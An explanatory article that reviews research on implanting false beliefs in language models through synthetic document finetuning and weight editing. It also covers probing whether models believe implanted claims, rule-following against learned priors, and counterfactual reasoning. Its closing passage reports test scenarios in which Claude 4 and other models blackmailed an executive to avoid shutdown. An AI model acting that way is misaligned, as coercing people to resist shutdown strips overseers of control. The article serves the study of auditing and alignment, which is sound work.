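Training on cake documents alone teaches a model that cakes bake at 450°F, but also that text is usually about cakes. Slocum and colleagues found that models trained this way brought up the implanted subject where it didn't belong. One model, which had learned a false account of how regulators assessed Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, mentioned the drug when asked what to consider in choosing a career in healthcare policy. Mixing in the web pages reduces this tendency because half of the training documents are then about other things.

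The second precaution is a short made-up tag at the start of every synthetic document, which the web pages don't have. The researchers mask the tag, meaning that they leave it out of the loss. For a document with tokens x₁ to xₙ, the loss is

loss = −Σ log p(xᵢ | tag, x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The model is never trained to produce the tag, but the tag is always present when it learns to predict a cake document, so it can learn to start writing about cakes only when it sees the tag. The claim itself could have become tied to the tag in the same way, and the model might then not have applied it when answering users, whose questions don't contain the tag. But the two precautions together greatly reduced unwanted mentions without much effect on belief depth.

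Without the precautions, some models could also name the implanted subject when told that they had recently been trained on something false. They named it about as often when told that the training had been on something true, so they probably named it because it was prominent, not because they had recognized the falsehood.

Implanted facts can also be too little in evidence. *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* (Højmark and Scheurer, 2026) describes work at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, in which models often recalled an implanted fact when asked about it directly but ignored it in tasks where it mattered. Højmark and Scheurer dropped the tag, and in some experiments the web pages too, to make the models use the facts more.

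Their models also lost some general ability. Between 2% and 10% of responses from gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, trailed off into random tokens or text resembling web pages, though Kimi K2.5 had almost none of this problem. Scores also fell on general benchmarks of knowledge and instruction-following. Højmark and Scheurer attribute part of the damage to training a finished chat model on documents that aren't in chat form.

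### Four grades of plausibility

How well a model adopts an implanted claim depends heavily on what it had already learned. Slocum and colleagues sorted their claims into four grades. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date at which its pretraining text ends.

| Grade | Example of a false claim | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025 | Nothing in the training text |
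| Before the knowledge cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022 | Reports of a recent event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic knowledge of the world |

The cake claim counts as egregious. Its full version also recommends frozen butter, vinegar and boiling water.

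The original model's probabilities predicted success better than these labels might suggest. Before any training, the researchers gave it questions with one true and one false option and recorded how much probability it put on the false one. That probability accounted for nearly 60% of the variation between claims on most measures of success. The model's plausibility ratings, given in words, predicted success less well.

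Success in implanting false claims about events after the cutoff is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers chose surprising real events. Before fine-tuning, the model often already assigned a higher probability to false versions in which those events never happened.

### Prompting and direct weight editing

For the prompting method, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 20 system prompts (text placed before the conversation) for each claim, and the researchers used the most convincing one.

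Direct weight editing calculates a small correction to the weights instead of training on documents. The version that Slocum and colleagues used, AlphaEdit, treats a weight matrix W in one feed-forward layer as a lookup table. A key k, which stands for a subject such as the best temperature for baking a cake, leads to a value v, which stands for 350°F. AlphaEdit looks for a correction Δ that makes the same key lead to the value for 450°F:

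(W + Δ)k = v(new)

Many corrections would do this. AlphaEdit also requires that ΔK₀ = 0, at least approximately, where K₀ is a collection of keys from other text (20,000 Wikipedia passages). The corrected matrix then gives the same values as before for those keys. This is meant to prevent the kind of interference that Palit and colleagues traced to overlapping keys.

This works best for a fact with a short subject and a short object, such as France and Paris. Descriptions of a whole imagined world don't fit that form, so the researchers had to split them into single sentences and edit those in one by one. On its own, a sentence like "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" doesn't identify the amendment, but adding the missing context makes the key stand for the whole phrase, so the edit attaches the new value to the wrong thing. Generating many rewordings of each sentence didn't reliably help.

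### Use in related tasks

Slocum and colleagues tested whether models used each claim in three kinds of task that never state it. For the cake claim, one practical task was to write code for a smart oven. A question about consequences covered safety rules for hot equipment in commercial bakeries. An estimation task asked for a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run because heat affects how quickly they wear out. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true one. The scores exclude answers it labeled ambiguous.

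Prompted models and models trained on synthetic documents both used most of the claims in all three kinds of task, although they used the egregious claims less often in the practical tasks. Models edited with AlphaEdit mostly failed to use the claims. In one case, the researchers implanted the claim that traders unconsciously place orders at prices related to the Fibonacci sequence, then asked the model to improve a trading algorithm without mentioning Fibonacci. The model trained on documents proposed building this effect into the algorithm and cited the invented researcher who had supposedly discovered it in 2018.

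The documents were all in English, but models gave answers consistent with the false claims about as often when asked in Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Korean as when asked in English.

### Resistance to challenge

On those tasks alone, a good prompt would look about as effective as training on 40,000 documents. The difference appeared when Slocum and colleagues challenged the models. In one test, they used the system prompt to tell the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, they showed the model a text containing the claim and asked what was false in it. In a third, a second language model argued against the claim over four turns.

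In these tests, prompted models often abandoned the false claim, while models trained on documents mostly kept it unless it was egregious. One claim was that Kansas voters had approved a constitutional amendment removing abortion protections in 2022, when they had rejected it. When warned about false training, the prompted model gave the true result, but the model trained on documents still answered that the amendment had passed, by 52% to 48%. The model edited with AlphaEdit also gave the true result, so the edit hadn't changed even this direct answer.

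Contradictory evidence was more effective than argument at getting models to abandon the implanted claims. Models trained on synthetic documents dropped their false claims much more often when a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the true facts. But a search result supporting a falsehood also easily swayed the original model, so the result reflects the influence of search results as much as the depth of the implanted claims. This susceptibility is still a practical weakness, since a model that browses the web may come across the truth.

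Longer reasoning did little to weaken implanted claims. The researchers implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model that can write out its reasoning before it answers. They told the model to look for contradictions and used four methods to lengthen its reasoning, including asking for a set number of steps and forcing an exact number of tokens. No method consistently weakened the claims. The researchers stopped at about 1,200 tokens because the model began to repeat itself.

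While reasoning about cakes, Qwen once noted that 350°F was common advice but settled on 450°F. The old fact was still available, but the new one overrode it. The model reversed its first position within a single answer in only 10% of cases or fewer. When it did, it usually moved toward the truth for egregious claims and toward the falsehood for more plausible ones. Since the model seldom reversed in either direction, the result may reflect how it reasons in general more than the strength of the implanted claims. Slocum and colleagues suggest that reasoning training may not yet reward models for questioning what they take to be true.

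### Using a law and calling it false

The clearest failure was a false law of gravity. Under Newton's inverse square law, doubling the distance between two objects cuts the force between them to a quarter. Under the implanted inverse cube law, the force would fall to an eighth. The model trained on the false law used it to solve physics problems. But when Slocum and colleagues asked it to criticize a text that stated the law, the model correctly identified the law as false.

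The true law, or at least enough information to reject the false one, was therefore still in the weights. The model could give the cube law a probability near one when solving a physics problem and near zero when critiquing it, so this isn't necessarily a mixed output. The training documents treated the cube law as true, so they presumably contained many more examples of applying it than of looking for errors in it.

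The request for criticism gave the model a hint by saying that the text included a false belief. But a hint isn't enough without the relevant knowledge. Given the same request, the model with the Kansas claim disputed minor details of an abortion ban, then repeated that the amendment had passed. Egregious claims also did badly when the researchers showed models full descriptions of the true and false worlds and asked which was more likely to be real.

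A developer who checked only physics problems would conclude that the cube law had replaced the square law. This apparent replacement might be enough for a model that only had to produce physics problems for an imaginary world, but it would be a poor basis for a safety measure that depended on the model not knowing the real law.

### What truth probes can and can't detect

A model might give false answers while its activations still mark them as false. Slocum and colleagues looked for this with truth probes. A truth probe takes the activations h at the end of a statement and calculates

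p(true) = σ(w · h + b)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The researchers fitted w and b on 200 true and false statements about which category something belongs to, such as whether a named airline is a company or a plant. Then they applied the probe to the implanted claims. They counted a success only when the probe classed the false claim as true and also classed the true version as false.

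By this standard, both prompting and synthetic documents worked for most claims except the egregious ones. But prompted models often abandoned the same claims under pressure, so passing this test isn't enough to show a deep change. The probe may detect what a model treats as true in the current conversation. When the researchers added the warning about false training, the probe's readings fell further for prompted models than for models trained on documents.

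An adversarial probe is harder to fool because its training data includes implanted claims, labelled with their real truth values. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and also used 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained a probe on 59 of these 60 subjects, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each subject. The probe could use any direction in the activations that separated true from false, as long as it also worked on a new subject.

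It caught most of the implanted falsehoods, but failed on all the claims about events after the knowledge cutoff and on three of the five about events before it. The three earlier failures are stronger evidence because the training text had contained the truth, whereas the model had little or no contrary knowledge to expose the later claims.

A model may still believe a claim that the probe flags, because activations also carry information unrelated to truth, such as the style of the text the model learned from. The researchers included implanted true facts in the probe's training to keep it from just detecting synthetic documents. When they left those facts out, the probe flagged more of the earlier events, which suggests that training on synthetic documents itself leaves a trace in the activations.

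To see what else the probe relied on, the researchers broke its direction down into interpretable parts. Some parts responded to false statements, as expected. Others responded to how normal or surprising something was, and the synthetic documents use words expressing surprise much more often than web pages do. The probe could therefore pick out an implanted claim without detecting disbelief. Another part, which responded to hypothetical scenarios, is harder to dismiss because it could mean that the model represents some implanted claims as suppositions.

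### Traces on unrelated text

Fine-tuning on one subject can also leave traces in activations when the text has nothing to do with it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared models before and after such training. They ran both versions on 10,000 ordinary texts and, at each of the first five tokens, averaged the difference in a middle layer:

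δ = average of (h after fine-tuning − h before)

They then translated δ into words. For a small model trained on the false cake claims, the words included "culinary" and "masterful". When they added a multiple of δ to the model's activations as it wrote, it responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with something resembling a manual for baking cakes.

Minder and colleagues studied 33 fine-tuned models, 20 of which had facts implanted through synthetic documents. They gave an AI agent the traces and asked it to work out what each model had been trained on. This agent was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the training as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times as good at identifying specific details.

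The researchers suspect a form of overfitting. All the fine-tuning texts share a subject, so a constant push toward that subject lowers the loss on all of them. When the researchers removed the push, the models did worse on the fine-tuning texts and better on unrelated ones. Palit and colleagues had found a similar shared shift when they taught models new facts. Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the traces, but sometimes made the training less effective.

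These traces show what the training was about, but not whether a model treats the claim as true. They matter most to researchers who plant a false belief in a model to test whether an auditing method can find it. If the training leaves an obvious trace, a method that finds the planted belief may not find beliefs that a model picked up through ordinary training.

### Believing or playing a part

A more basic objection is that researchers can't tell from behavior whether a model believes something or is role-playing a believer. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, an online essay, makes this objection to current belief tests in general. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises it about synthetic documents, and adds that a belief may hold only in some contexts. Fine-tuning doesn't make it easier to find out what a model believes,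 since researchers still have to use the same tests they would use on any other model.

To separate belief from pretence, Slocum and colleagues told an ordinary model to pretend that a claim was true. It did well on direct questions but poorly when they also told it to scrutinize its reasoning. They then tested situations in which a false answer would cause real harm. For subtle claims and events before the cutoff, the pretending model gave false answers much less often than the model trained on documents. This is evidence that the trained model wasn't simply pretending, but *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* calls harmful beliefs only a slightly better test, because models sometimes play along with them.

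In another experiment, the researchers put a notice at the top of every synthetic document saying it was false and designed to mislead language models. The notice made the training less effective at implanting egregious claims but made little or no difference for other claims, even though the models could identify the documents as false when asked. The researchers also trained a model on chats whose system prompt told it to pretend that the false claim was true. The model stopped giving the false answers once they removed that prompt.

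They suggest that in the second case the training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. If so, synthetic documents do something different from teaching an explicit role. The experiment can't rule out that the model plays an unstated role in every conversation, but it's not clear what test would distinguish such a role from a belief.

### A later test, and its side effect

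In November 2026, a second team, Sutradhar and Roger, repeated many of these tests on a smaller model. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, they trained 25 versions of Qwen3-8B, each on 10,000 synthetic documents about one false fact. They used these models as the standard for judging their own method, which requires fewer resources.

They also read the models' activations with the Jacobian lens, a new refinement of the logit lens. They measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in a model's middle layers as it wrote about a claim. When a model wrote about the falsehood it had been trained on, the readings were roughly as low as for true facts. The readings stayed high for other falsehoods, so the training had not simply switched off the model's response to false claims.

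However, models trained on a single false fact also lost much of the original model's ability to tell real things from invented ones. Sutradhar and Roger tested this by asking the models whether various things were real or fictional, and comparing the probability they gave the answer "real" for 24 real things and 24 fictional ones. The models' scores on three standard benchmarks of knowledge, science and mathematics hardly changed, so those benchmarks would not have revealed the problem.

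The cheaper method trains one model on documents about many false facts, with each document preceded by its fact in the prompt, so that the model will accept any fact placed there, even a new one. On simple questions about new facts, the original model used the fact without citing the prompt as its source in 9% of answers. After training on 10,000 facts, that share rose to 86%. The trained model kept most of its ability to tell real things from invented ones, but it gave up the facts more readily when challenged than the models trained on a single fact.

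Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for using a fact without mentioning where it came from. This raised its scores, but they warn that the model may only have learned not to mention the prompt.

All of these experiments implanted claims of fact. Slocum and colleagues say they did not test norms or larger systems of connected beliefs. Developers also use documents to teach norms, but a truth probe can't show whether a model has adopted a rule of conduct, because a rule isn't true or false the way a claim about baking temperature is.

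## Stated rules that go against what the model has learned

A developer can also put a new rule in the prompt without changing the weights. This leaves the old habit in place, so the question is whether the rule overrides it. Programs make a good test because a computer can work out exactly what the rule requires. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models short programs and a complete set of rules for running them, then asked for the final value of every variable.

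In a test called PLSemanticsBench, researchers ran programs under three versions of a programming language's rules. The first kept the usual meanings. The second swapped the meanings of familiar operators, so that plus meant subtraction, minus meant addition, and "less than" and "greater than" were reversed. The third replaced operators and keywords with letters from the rarely seen Caucasian Albanian script, so the model had rules to follow but no learned meanings to override.

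### One program, four outcomes

The first three lines of the program below come from *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group. The loop was added for this example.

```
a = 3045
b = 1078
ans = a + b
while (ans < 5000) { ans = ans + b }
```

Under the usual meanings, ans starts at 4123. That is less than 5000, so the loop adds 1078 and stops at 5201. Under the swapped meanings, ans starts at 3045 − 1078 = 1967. The loop runs only while ans is greater than 5000, so it never starts, and ans stays at 1967.

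A model that slips back into the old meaning of just one operator gets a different result again:

| Meaning given to + | Meaning given to < | Final value of ans |
|---|---|---|
| Addition (old) | Less than (old) | 5201 |
| Subtraction (new) | Greater than (new) | 1967 |
| Addition (old) | Greater than (new) | 4123 |
| Subtraction (new) | Less than (old) | None, because the loop never ends |

A conflict between two rules can produce answers that fit neither. Suppose a program uses swapped operators five times, the model independently picks the old or new meaning with equal probability each time, and every combination gives a different result. The final answer is then spread evenly over 32 values. The output at each step is a mix of just two meanings, but the final answers alone look diffuse.

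### What the swap did to accuracy

The table shows how often selected models got every final value right on 162 human-written programs with a median length of 19 lines.

| Model | Usual meanings | Swapped meanings | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 97% | 94% |
| GPT-5-mini | 99% | 79% | 94% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 41% | 84% |
| QwQ 32B | 98% | 71% | 82% |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 93% | 21% | 72% |
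| Llama 3.3 70B, reasoning step by step | 75% | 3% | 56% |

The last column matters most. Llama could run more than half of the programs when the symbols were unfamiliar, but almost none when familiar symbols were given other meanings. Unfamiliar rules account for some of its losses, and the symbols' old meanings account for most of the rest. Thimmaiah and colleagues also tested whether the models could read the rules by asking them to match formal rules with plain-language descriptions. Most models were nearly perfect, even on the swapped rules.

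Other evidence suggests that following formal rules isn't the main difficulty when nothing contradicts them. In *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026) gave models the rules of 35 games in a logical language and asked them to predict the position after a move. Gemini 2.5 Pro got the whole position right more than 95% of the time.

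Asking Llama to reason step by step raised its accuracy under the usual meanings from 29% to 75%, but did not improve it under the swapped ones. Accuracy could also depend heavily on how the researchers wrote the rules. QwQ scored 71% with swapped rules in one formal notation and 7% in another that broke each calculation into smaller steps.

These scores don't show how often a model ignored the rule, because a single mistake can make the result wrong. A model that applied the new meanings correctly 95% of the time would get through 20 steps without a mistake only 36% of the time. The strongest model, Gemini, also had trouble with long programs. On machine-generated programs with a median of 794 lines, its accuracy was 69% with the usual meanings, 49% with new symbols and 26% with swapped ones.

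In the follow-up, Marinov and colleagues set an easier task, in which a model only had to decide whether a program would run and, if not, which rule it broke. On the human-written programs, the swap lowered accuracy by a median of 19 percentage points, while new symbols lowered it by 32. The swap barely affects this task, so the result only seems to reverse the earlier pattern. Of the five planted faults, only division by zero depends on a swapped operator. Another fault is a "break" command outside a loop, and the new symbols replace "break" itself.

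### Newer models and ordinary instructions

*Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) tested more realistic rules than a redefined plus sign. In it, 12 more recent models worked as coding agents under the kinds of rules that real software projects set. The researchers labelled a rule "against-prior" if it went against what models do without it. Where they could, they checked this by running the task without the rule, and otherwise they used their own judgment.

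All 12 models did worse on these rules. Claude Opus 4.7 followed 85.9% of all rules and 78.6% of the against-prior ones, and GPT-5.5 followed 83.1% and 77.0%. Across the models, the gap between the two scores ranged from 3.6 to 7.4 points. This gap understates the difference because the against-prior rules make up about half of the overall score. Compared with the remaining rules, the average gap is about 12 points.

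Some of that gap doesn't come from failed overrides, because a model passes a rule that matches its default even if it ignores the rule. It is more useful to know that these models followed between 66% and 79% of the rules that opposed their habits. Models now usually follow such rules, but far from reliably.

Newer models do much worse when they have to infer the new rule instead of being told it. In *SciGame*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to work out scientific laws from four observations. For classic laws, the models found the exact formula 58.6% of the time on average. No model found any of these laws after the researchers altered them. For laws from papers published in 2026, after the models were trained, altering the laws lowered the average from 21.3% to 8.9%.

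The alterations can make a formula more complicated, which may explain part of both drops. But the altered classics were harder to find than the altered new laws, as one would expect if knowing the original law interferes. When GPT-6 Astra could choose its own experiments, it found 16.7% of the altered new laws and 1.7% of the altered classics.

### What happens to the probabilities

Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, measured word probabilities in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They told the model, for example, to interpret "letter" as if it were "mouse", then asked it to continue "The cat chased the tiny gray". Averaged over 870 word pairs, the probability of the substitute word rose from 0% to 59%, while that of the natural word fell from 18% to 2%. The model followed the rule instead of its learned habit, with hardly any mixing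 of the two. It also became more certain, as the combined probability of the two words rose from 18% to 61%.

When the single sentence "The mouse eats crumbs" followed the instruction, the model went back to preferring "mouse". "The letter eats crumbs" changed almost nothing. Neither kind of sentence had much effect without the instruction. Going back to "mouse" may not have violated the instruction, which gave "letter" a new meaning but didn't take away the meaning of "mouse".

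In *Code over Words*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) found a prior that was harder to override in situations from *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game in which players rewrite the rules by moving words around. A rule might make lava safe or make the player the wall. The researchers subtracted the probability of the move that fits the prior from the probability of the move that fits the rule. For Llama 3 70B, the difference was −0.18 when the rules were in prose and +0.29 when they were in code. With prose, larger models often did worse than smaller ones.

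Code may help because it removes the everyday associations of "lava" and "wall". It can't do this for a plus sign, because the model learned the sign's usual meaning partly from code.

Xu and colleagues also fine-tuned models on pairs of identical scenes with contradictory rules. In one copy the wall blocks the player, and in the other the player can walk through it. A model that uses only the scene can do no better than split its probability between the two outcomes, so it has to use the rule to lower the loss further. This trains the model to follow the stated rule, without training it to believe that walls are always solid or always passable.

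### Reasoning from a false premise

A harder case requires the model to override one fact and keep another. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, give the example "If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" The model has to ignore where Paris really is but still remember that the tower is in Paris.

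In their main test, the researchers gave models a premise about cause and effect and asked a yes-or-no question. For example, one premise was that excessive rain causes deserts to expand, and the question was whether excessive rain promotes cactus growth. GPT-4o and GPT-5 were at least 90% accurate when the premise agreed with what they had learned. When the premise contradicted it, accuracy fell to nearly 50%, about what guessing would achieve, and the researchers describe the answers as swinging between the premise and the stored facts. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 160 worked examples improved accuracy only slightly on these contradictory premises. When the premise was new to the model but didn't contradict what it had learned, fine-tuning raised accuracy from between 60% and 75% to about 90%.

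The wording of the prompts may have contributed to the low scores. One prompt told models to "feel free to extrapolate beyond the given context". Models needed to do this to use their stored knowledge, but the instruction could also leave it unclear whether the question was about the imagined world or the real one.

To find out why fine-tuning helped so little, Yamin and colleagues trained small models from scratch on an invented network of facts. Every question required two linked facts. They then fine-tuned the models on questions with a false premise. A third of these premises changed the first fact, a third changed the second, and a third had no bearing on the answer.

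The models soon learned the shortcut of repeating whatever answer the premise contained. This works when the premise changes the second fact, as in the Eiffel Tower question, where the answer is Italy. It fails when the premise is irrelevant, such as one that puts New York in Canada when the question is about the Eiffel Tower. The models hadn't learned when to use a premise, and they never did well on irrelevant ones, although these made up a third of the training questions.

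To check whether fine-tuning itself had damaged the stored facts, the researchers fine-tuned a model to write out both linked facts before answering, with no false premise. It reached 100% accuracy, so fine-tuning in general was not the problem.

The models did learn when to override stored facts if the researchers mixed the false premises into pretraining. Accuracy then approached 100%, even on the hardest of the three kinds of question, and marking the false-premise examples with a special token made learning faster. Yamin and colleagues suggest that learning to override late in training interferes with facts already stored, but they also warn that counterfactual pretraining can harm performance on factual tasks.

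The small models relied too much on the premise, while GPT-4o and GPT-5 struggled mainly when the premise contradicted what they had learned. The researchers attribute the difference to the training that commercial models receive to keep them factual, but they didn't test this explanation.

Longer what-if questions remain difficult for later models. In *The Illusion of What If* (2026), GPT-5.5 had the best score, 64.62, ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.11. The benchmark asks models open-ended questions about what would follow in an imagined world, so a low score may reflect gaps in reasoning as well as a failure to accept the premise.

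### Interference between answering and refusing

A trained rule can also make a model less likely to give the answer it learned, without supplying a replacement. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-option questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When they put a statement of harmful intent before each question, accuracy fell to 48.1%. They reported this in *Circuits Updates*, a set of preliminary research notes from Anthropic.

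The model had not lost the answers. The researchers tracked features, patterns in the activations that respond to something recognizable. A feature that marks the correct answer was still more active on the correct option than on the wrong one in 93% of cases.

The problem arose at the next stage, when attention heads select which option to carry forward. A head gives each option a score made up of contributions from many pairs of features. The higher an option's score, the more attention it gets. Normally the correct-answer feature raises the score of the right option. When the harmful statement is present, a feature associated with refusing and offering an alternative interacts with features that detect harm, which lowers the scores of options that look harmful.

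This can produce a near tie. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the correct option scores 4 and the wrong one 0, so attention divides about 98 to 2. If the refusal signal lowers the correct option's score by 3.8 and leaves the other unchanged, the scores become 0.2 and 0, and attention divides about 55 to 45. The correct-answer signal still contributes its full 4 points, but the opposing signal almost cancels it, and a little more interference would put the wrong option ahead.

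Goel and colleagues tested the explanation by suppressing the refusal feature, which restored accuracy to 93%. Strengthening the harm-detection feature on the wrong option also raised accuracy, to 81%. In the invented example, that would be like taking 3.8 points from both options, which restores the original difference.

The attention scores of the two options were often close, which suggests that the model had low confidence despite intact knowledge. Its accuracy of 48.1% doesn't prove that it was unsure about each question, because it could have been confidently right on some and confidently wrong on others, and the note doesn't report the probability of each answer. Before it was trained as an assistant, the same model scored 100% even with the harmful statements, so the interference appeared only after that training.

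### When a learned rule stops working

Sometimes the evidence against a prior arrives gradually. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) studied this in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, using text games where a key usually opens a locked chest. In most games, the key works 80% of the time. In a few, the lock has changed, so the key never works but another tool, such as a hammer, does. A failed attempt with the key looks the same in both kinds of game.

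If a share v of locks have changed, the probability that a given lock has changed after the key fails k times is

π(k) = v / (v + (1 − v) · 0.2ᵏ)

With v = 0.05, this is 21% after one failure and 57% after two. After one failure, another try with the key succeeds with probability 0.79 × 0.8 = 0.63, so the player should keep the key. After two failures, that probability falls to 0.43 × 0.8 = 0.35, so the hammer is better.

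The researchers trained small models from scratch on 9 million games played by a scripted player that switched tools with probability π(k). They then applied reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model makes its own attempts and training favours those that earn a reward. The table shows the model's probability of choosing the hammer over the key.

| Failures of the key | Probability that the lock has changed | Hammer, before RL | Hammer, after RL |
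|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 22% | 10% |
| 2 | 57% | 56% | 77% |

Before RL, the models matched the proportions in their training text. RL moved them toward the better tool in both cases, which was the key after one failure and the hammer after two. The models are rewarded for opening the chest, so choosing tools in a way that accurately reflects the uncertainty gets less reward than always choosing the better one.

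This worked only when the model already tried the hammer often enough. When the training games showed the switch in 1 of every 23 decisions after two failures, 9 of 10 runs with small groups of attempts learned it. At 1 in 232 or rarer, none of the 90 runs learned it. In those runs, the key kept earning rewards, so RL strengthened the prior and cut the hammer's small probability by a quarter to a half.

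The algorithm explains why. The model makes a group of attempts at the same puzzle, and training compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If every attempt fails, there is no difference to learn from. A group can teach the switch only if at least one attempt uses the hammer and wins. If a single attempt at puzzle i does so with probability qᵢ, and each group has N attempts, the expected number of successful groups is

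Σ [1 − (1 − qᵢ)ᴺ]

summed over all the groups in the run. About 35 expected successes gave even odds of learning the switch, 10 gave odds of one in ten, and 80 gave nine in ten.

This count is higher with many small groups than with a few large ones. If there are 102,400 attempts, 5% of locks are changed, and an attempt at a changed lock has a 2% chance of winning with the hammer, groups of 4 give about 99 successful groups. Groups of 256 give only about 20, even though the hammer wins equally often. In the experiments, 9 of 10 runs with groups of 4 learned the switch, compared with 1 of 10 with groups of 256. More training could also make up for rarity. At 1 in 232, 15 of 20 runs succeeded with four to eight times the original budget.

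Most runs learned the switch for all nine test rules or for none. In one run, the model never tried the new tool on one of the rules, yet its probability of switching on that rule rose by 93 points. It had apparently learned a general habit of trying something else after repeated failure. RL hadn't erased the link between key and chest, since the best strategy still starts with the key. The threshold of 35 is specific to these games, and the models had at most 85 million weights, so it is not a forecast for large commercial models.

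### The case for keeping both answers

In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham Van and Tran (2026) argue that a system shouldn't have a fixed policy for such conflicts. They consider a model that answers questions using retrieved documents. When a document contradicts the model's memory, either could be wrong. They propose that the system keep both answers, estimate a probability for each, and commit to one only if its probability is above one half.

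The threshold follows from the scoring rule. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and declining to answer earns 0. If an answer is right with probability q, giving it earns q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 points on average, which is positive only when q is greater than 0.5.

The probabilities should also depend on how reliable the documents are overall. Suppose a system learned from data in which one document in four was right, and it gives a document's claim of 450°F a probability of 0.5. If three documents in four are right where the system is used, the probability should rise to 0.9 on the same evidence. If only one in ten is right, it should fall to 0.25, and the system shouldn't answer 450°F. A fixed policy of trusting documents, or of trusting memory, ignores this difference, so it must do badly in some settings.

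The size of the disagreement between a document and the model's memory doesn't show which one to trust either. One method gives a document more weight the more it changes the model's output. On questions that Llama 3.1 8B could answer correctly from memory, this method produced a wrong answer for 70% of the misleading documents, compared with 20% when the model read them in the ordinary way.

Pham Van and Tran scored systems on their own benchmark by subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. Their system scored 45.3 with a Qwen model, and the best alternative scored 29.4. On a test of housing law, where the model's own answers were wrong 60% of the time, their system scored 2.0, compared with 11.4 for ordinary reading. Its confidence estimates also transferred poorly to another set of documents, so they can cause errors themselves.

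### When a mixed output is a fault

The argument for keeping both answers applies to claims that might be false, but not to rules stated by someone with the authority to set them. If a user declares that plus means subtraction, the old answer of 5201 is wrong, and any probability the model still gives it is an error. The same is true of a bakery's instruction to add 100 degrees to every recipe.

When the evidence is really divided, a mixed output can summarize it accurately, but sampling from that output is a poor way to answer. Suppose a model correctly gives 450°F a probability of 0.7 and 350°F a probability of 0.3. If it picks at random in those proportions, it is right 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, while always answering 450°F is right 70% of the time. A user who receives one sampled answer also doesn't learn that the other is possible. The model can avoid this by stating both answers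 with their probabilities, unless the task requires a single action, as in the key and hammer example.

### Other reasons for low confidence

A model may give an uncertain answer because a rule conflicts with what it has learned, but other possible causes each need a different check.

| Possible cause | Check | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict with a prior | Add up the probabilities of the old and new answers | The total is near 1 and both have a substantial share |
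| Ambiguous question | Spell out the missing detail | The uncertainty disappears |
| Interference from refusal | Remove the wording that suggests harm | The correct answer returns |
| General damage | Set a similar task with no conflict | Performance is also worse there |
| Ignorance | Ask several times without the rule or document | The answers keep changing, with no favourite |

*Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?* (2026) has a design suited to checking for ambiguity. It uses 20 kinds of programming task that each leave one decision open, such as how to handle duplicates. Each task has two reference programs that make this decision differently. The researchers compare the code a model writes when the decision is left open with the code it writes when they state the rule. If a model can follow either rule when told which to use, its earlier uncertainty came from the ambiguous task description.

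Testing for general damage requires a comparison task that is similarly difficult but doesn't conflict with what the model has learned. The new symbols in PLSemanticsBench serve this purpose, as does the control in which Yamin and colleagues fine-tuned a model without false premises. If performance drops only on the conflicting task, general damage is an unlikely explanation.

To test whether a model lacks a fact, Pham Van and Tran ask it for relevant facts six times and count how often each one appears. A fact the model knows should appear almost every time, and a guess only sometimes. The pattern of the other answers also matters, because a model with two conflicting values, such as 350 and 450°F, will vary its answer too, but only between those two. Even a consistent answer doesn't guarantee knowledge. The models that Zucchet and colleagues trained gave confident wrong answers about people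 they had never seen, and such a model could repeat the same mistake all six times.

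## Rules of conduct trained into AI assistants

A rule in the prompt, such as a bakery's temperature rule, can be left out for the next customer. AI companies want some rules to hold in every conversation, so they train them into the model's weights. These rules can conflict with what the model learned in pretraining. Many AI systems in fiction and online discussion lie or fight to stay switched on, while a company's rules require its assistant to be honest and accept shutdown.

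When the assistant itself acts, a rule of conduct has to reliably override the conflicting patterns the model learned earlier. But it must not erase them, because a novelist may want help writing about a scheming computer.

### Blackmail and science fiction

Anthropic, which develops Claude, tests models with invented dilemmas. In one, a model working as a company's email assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed the executive, as did models from other companies.

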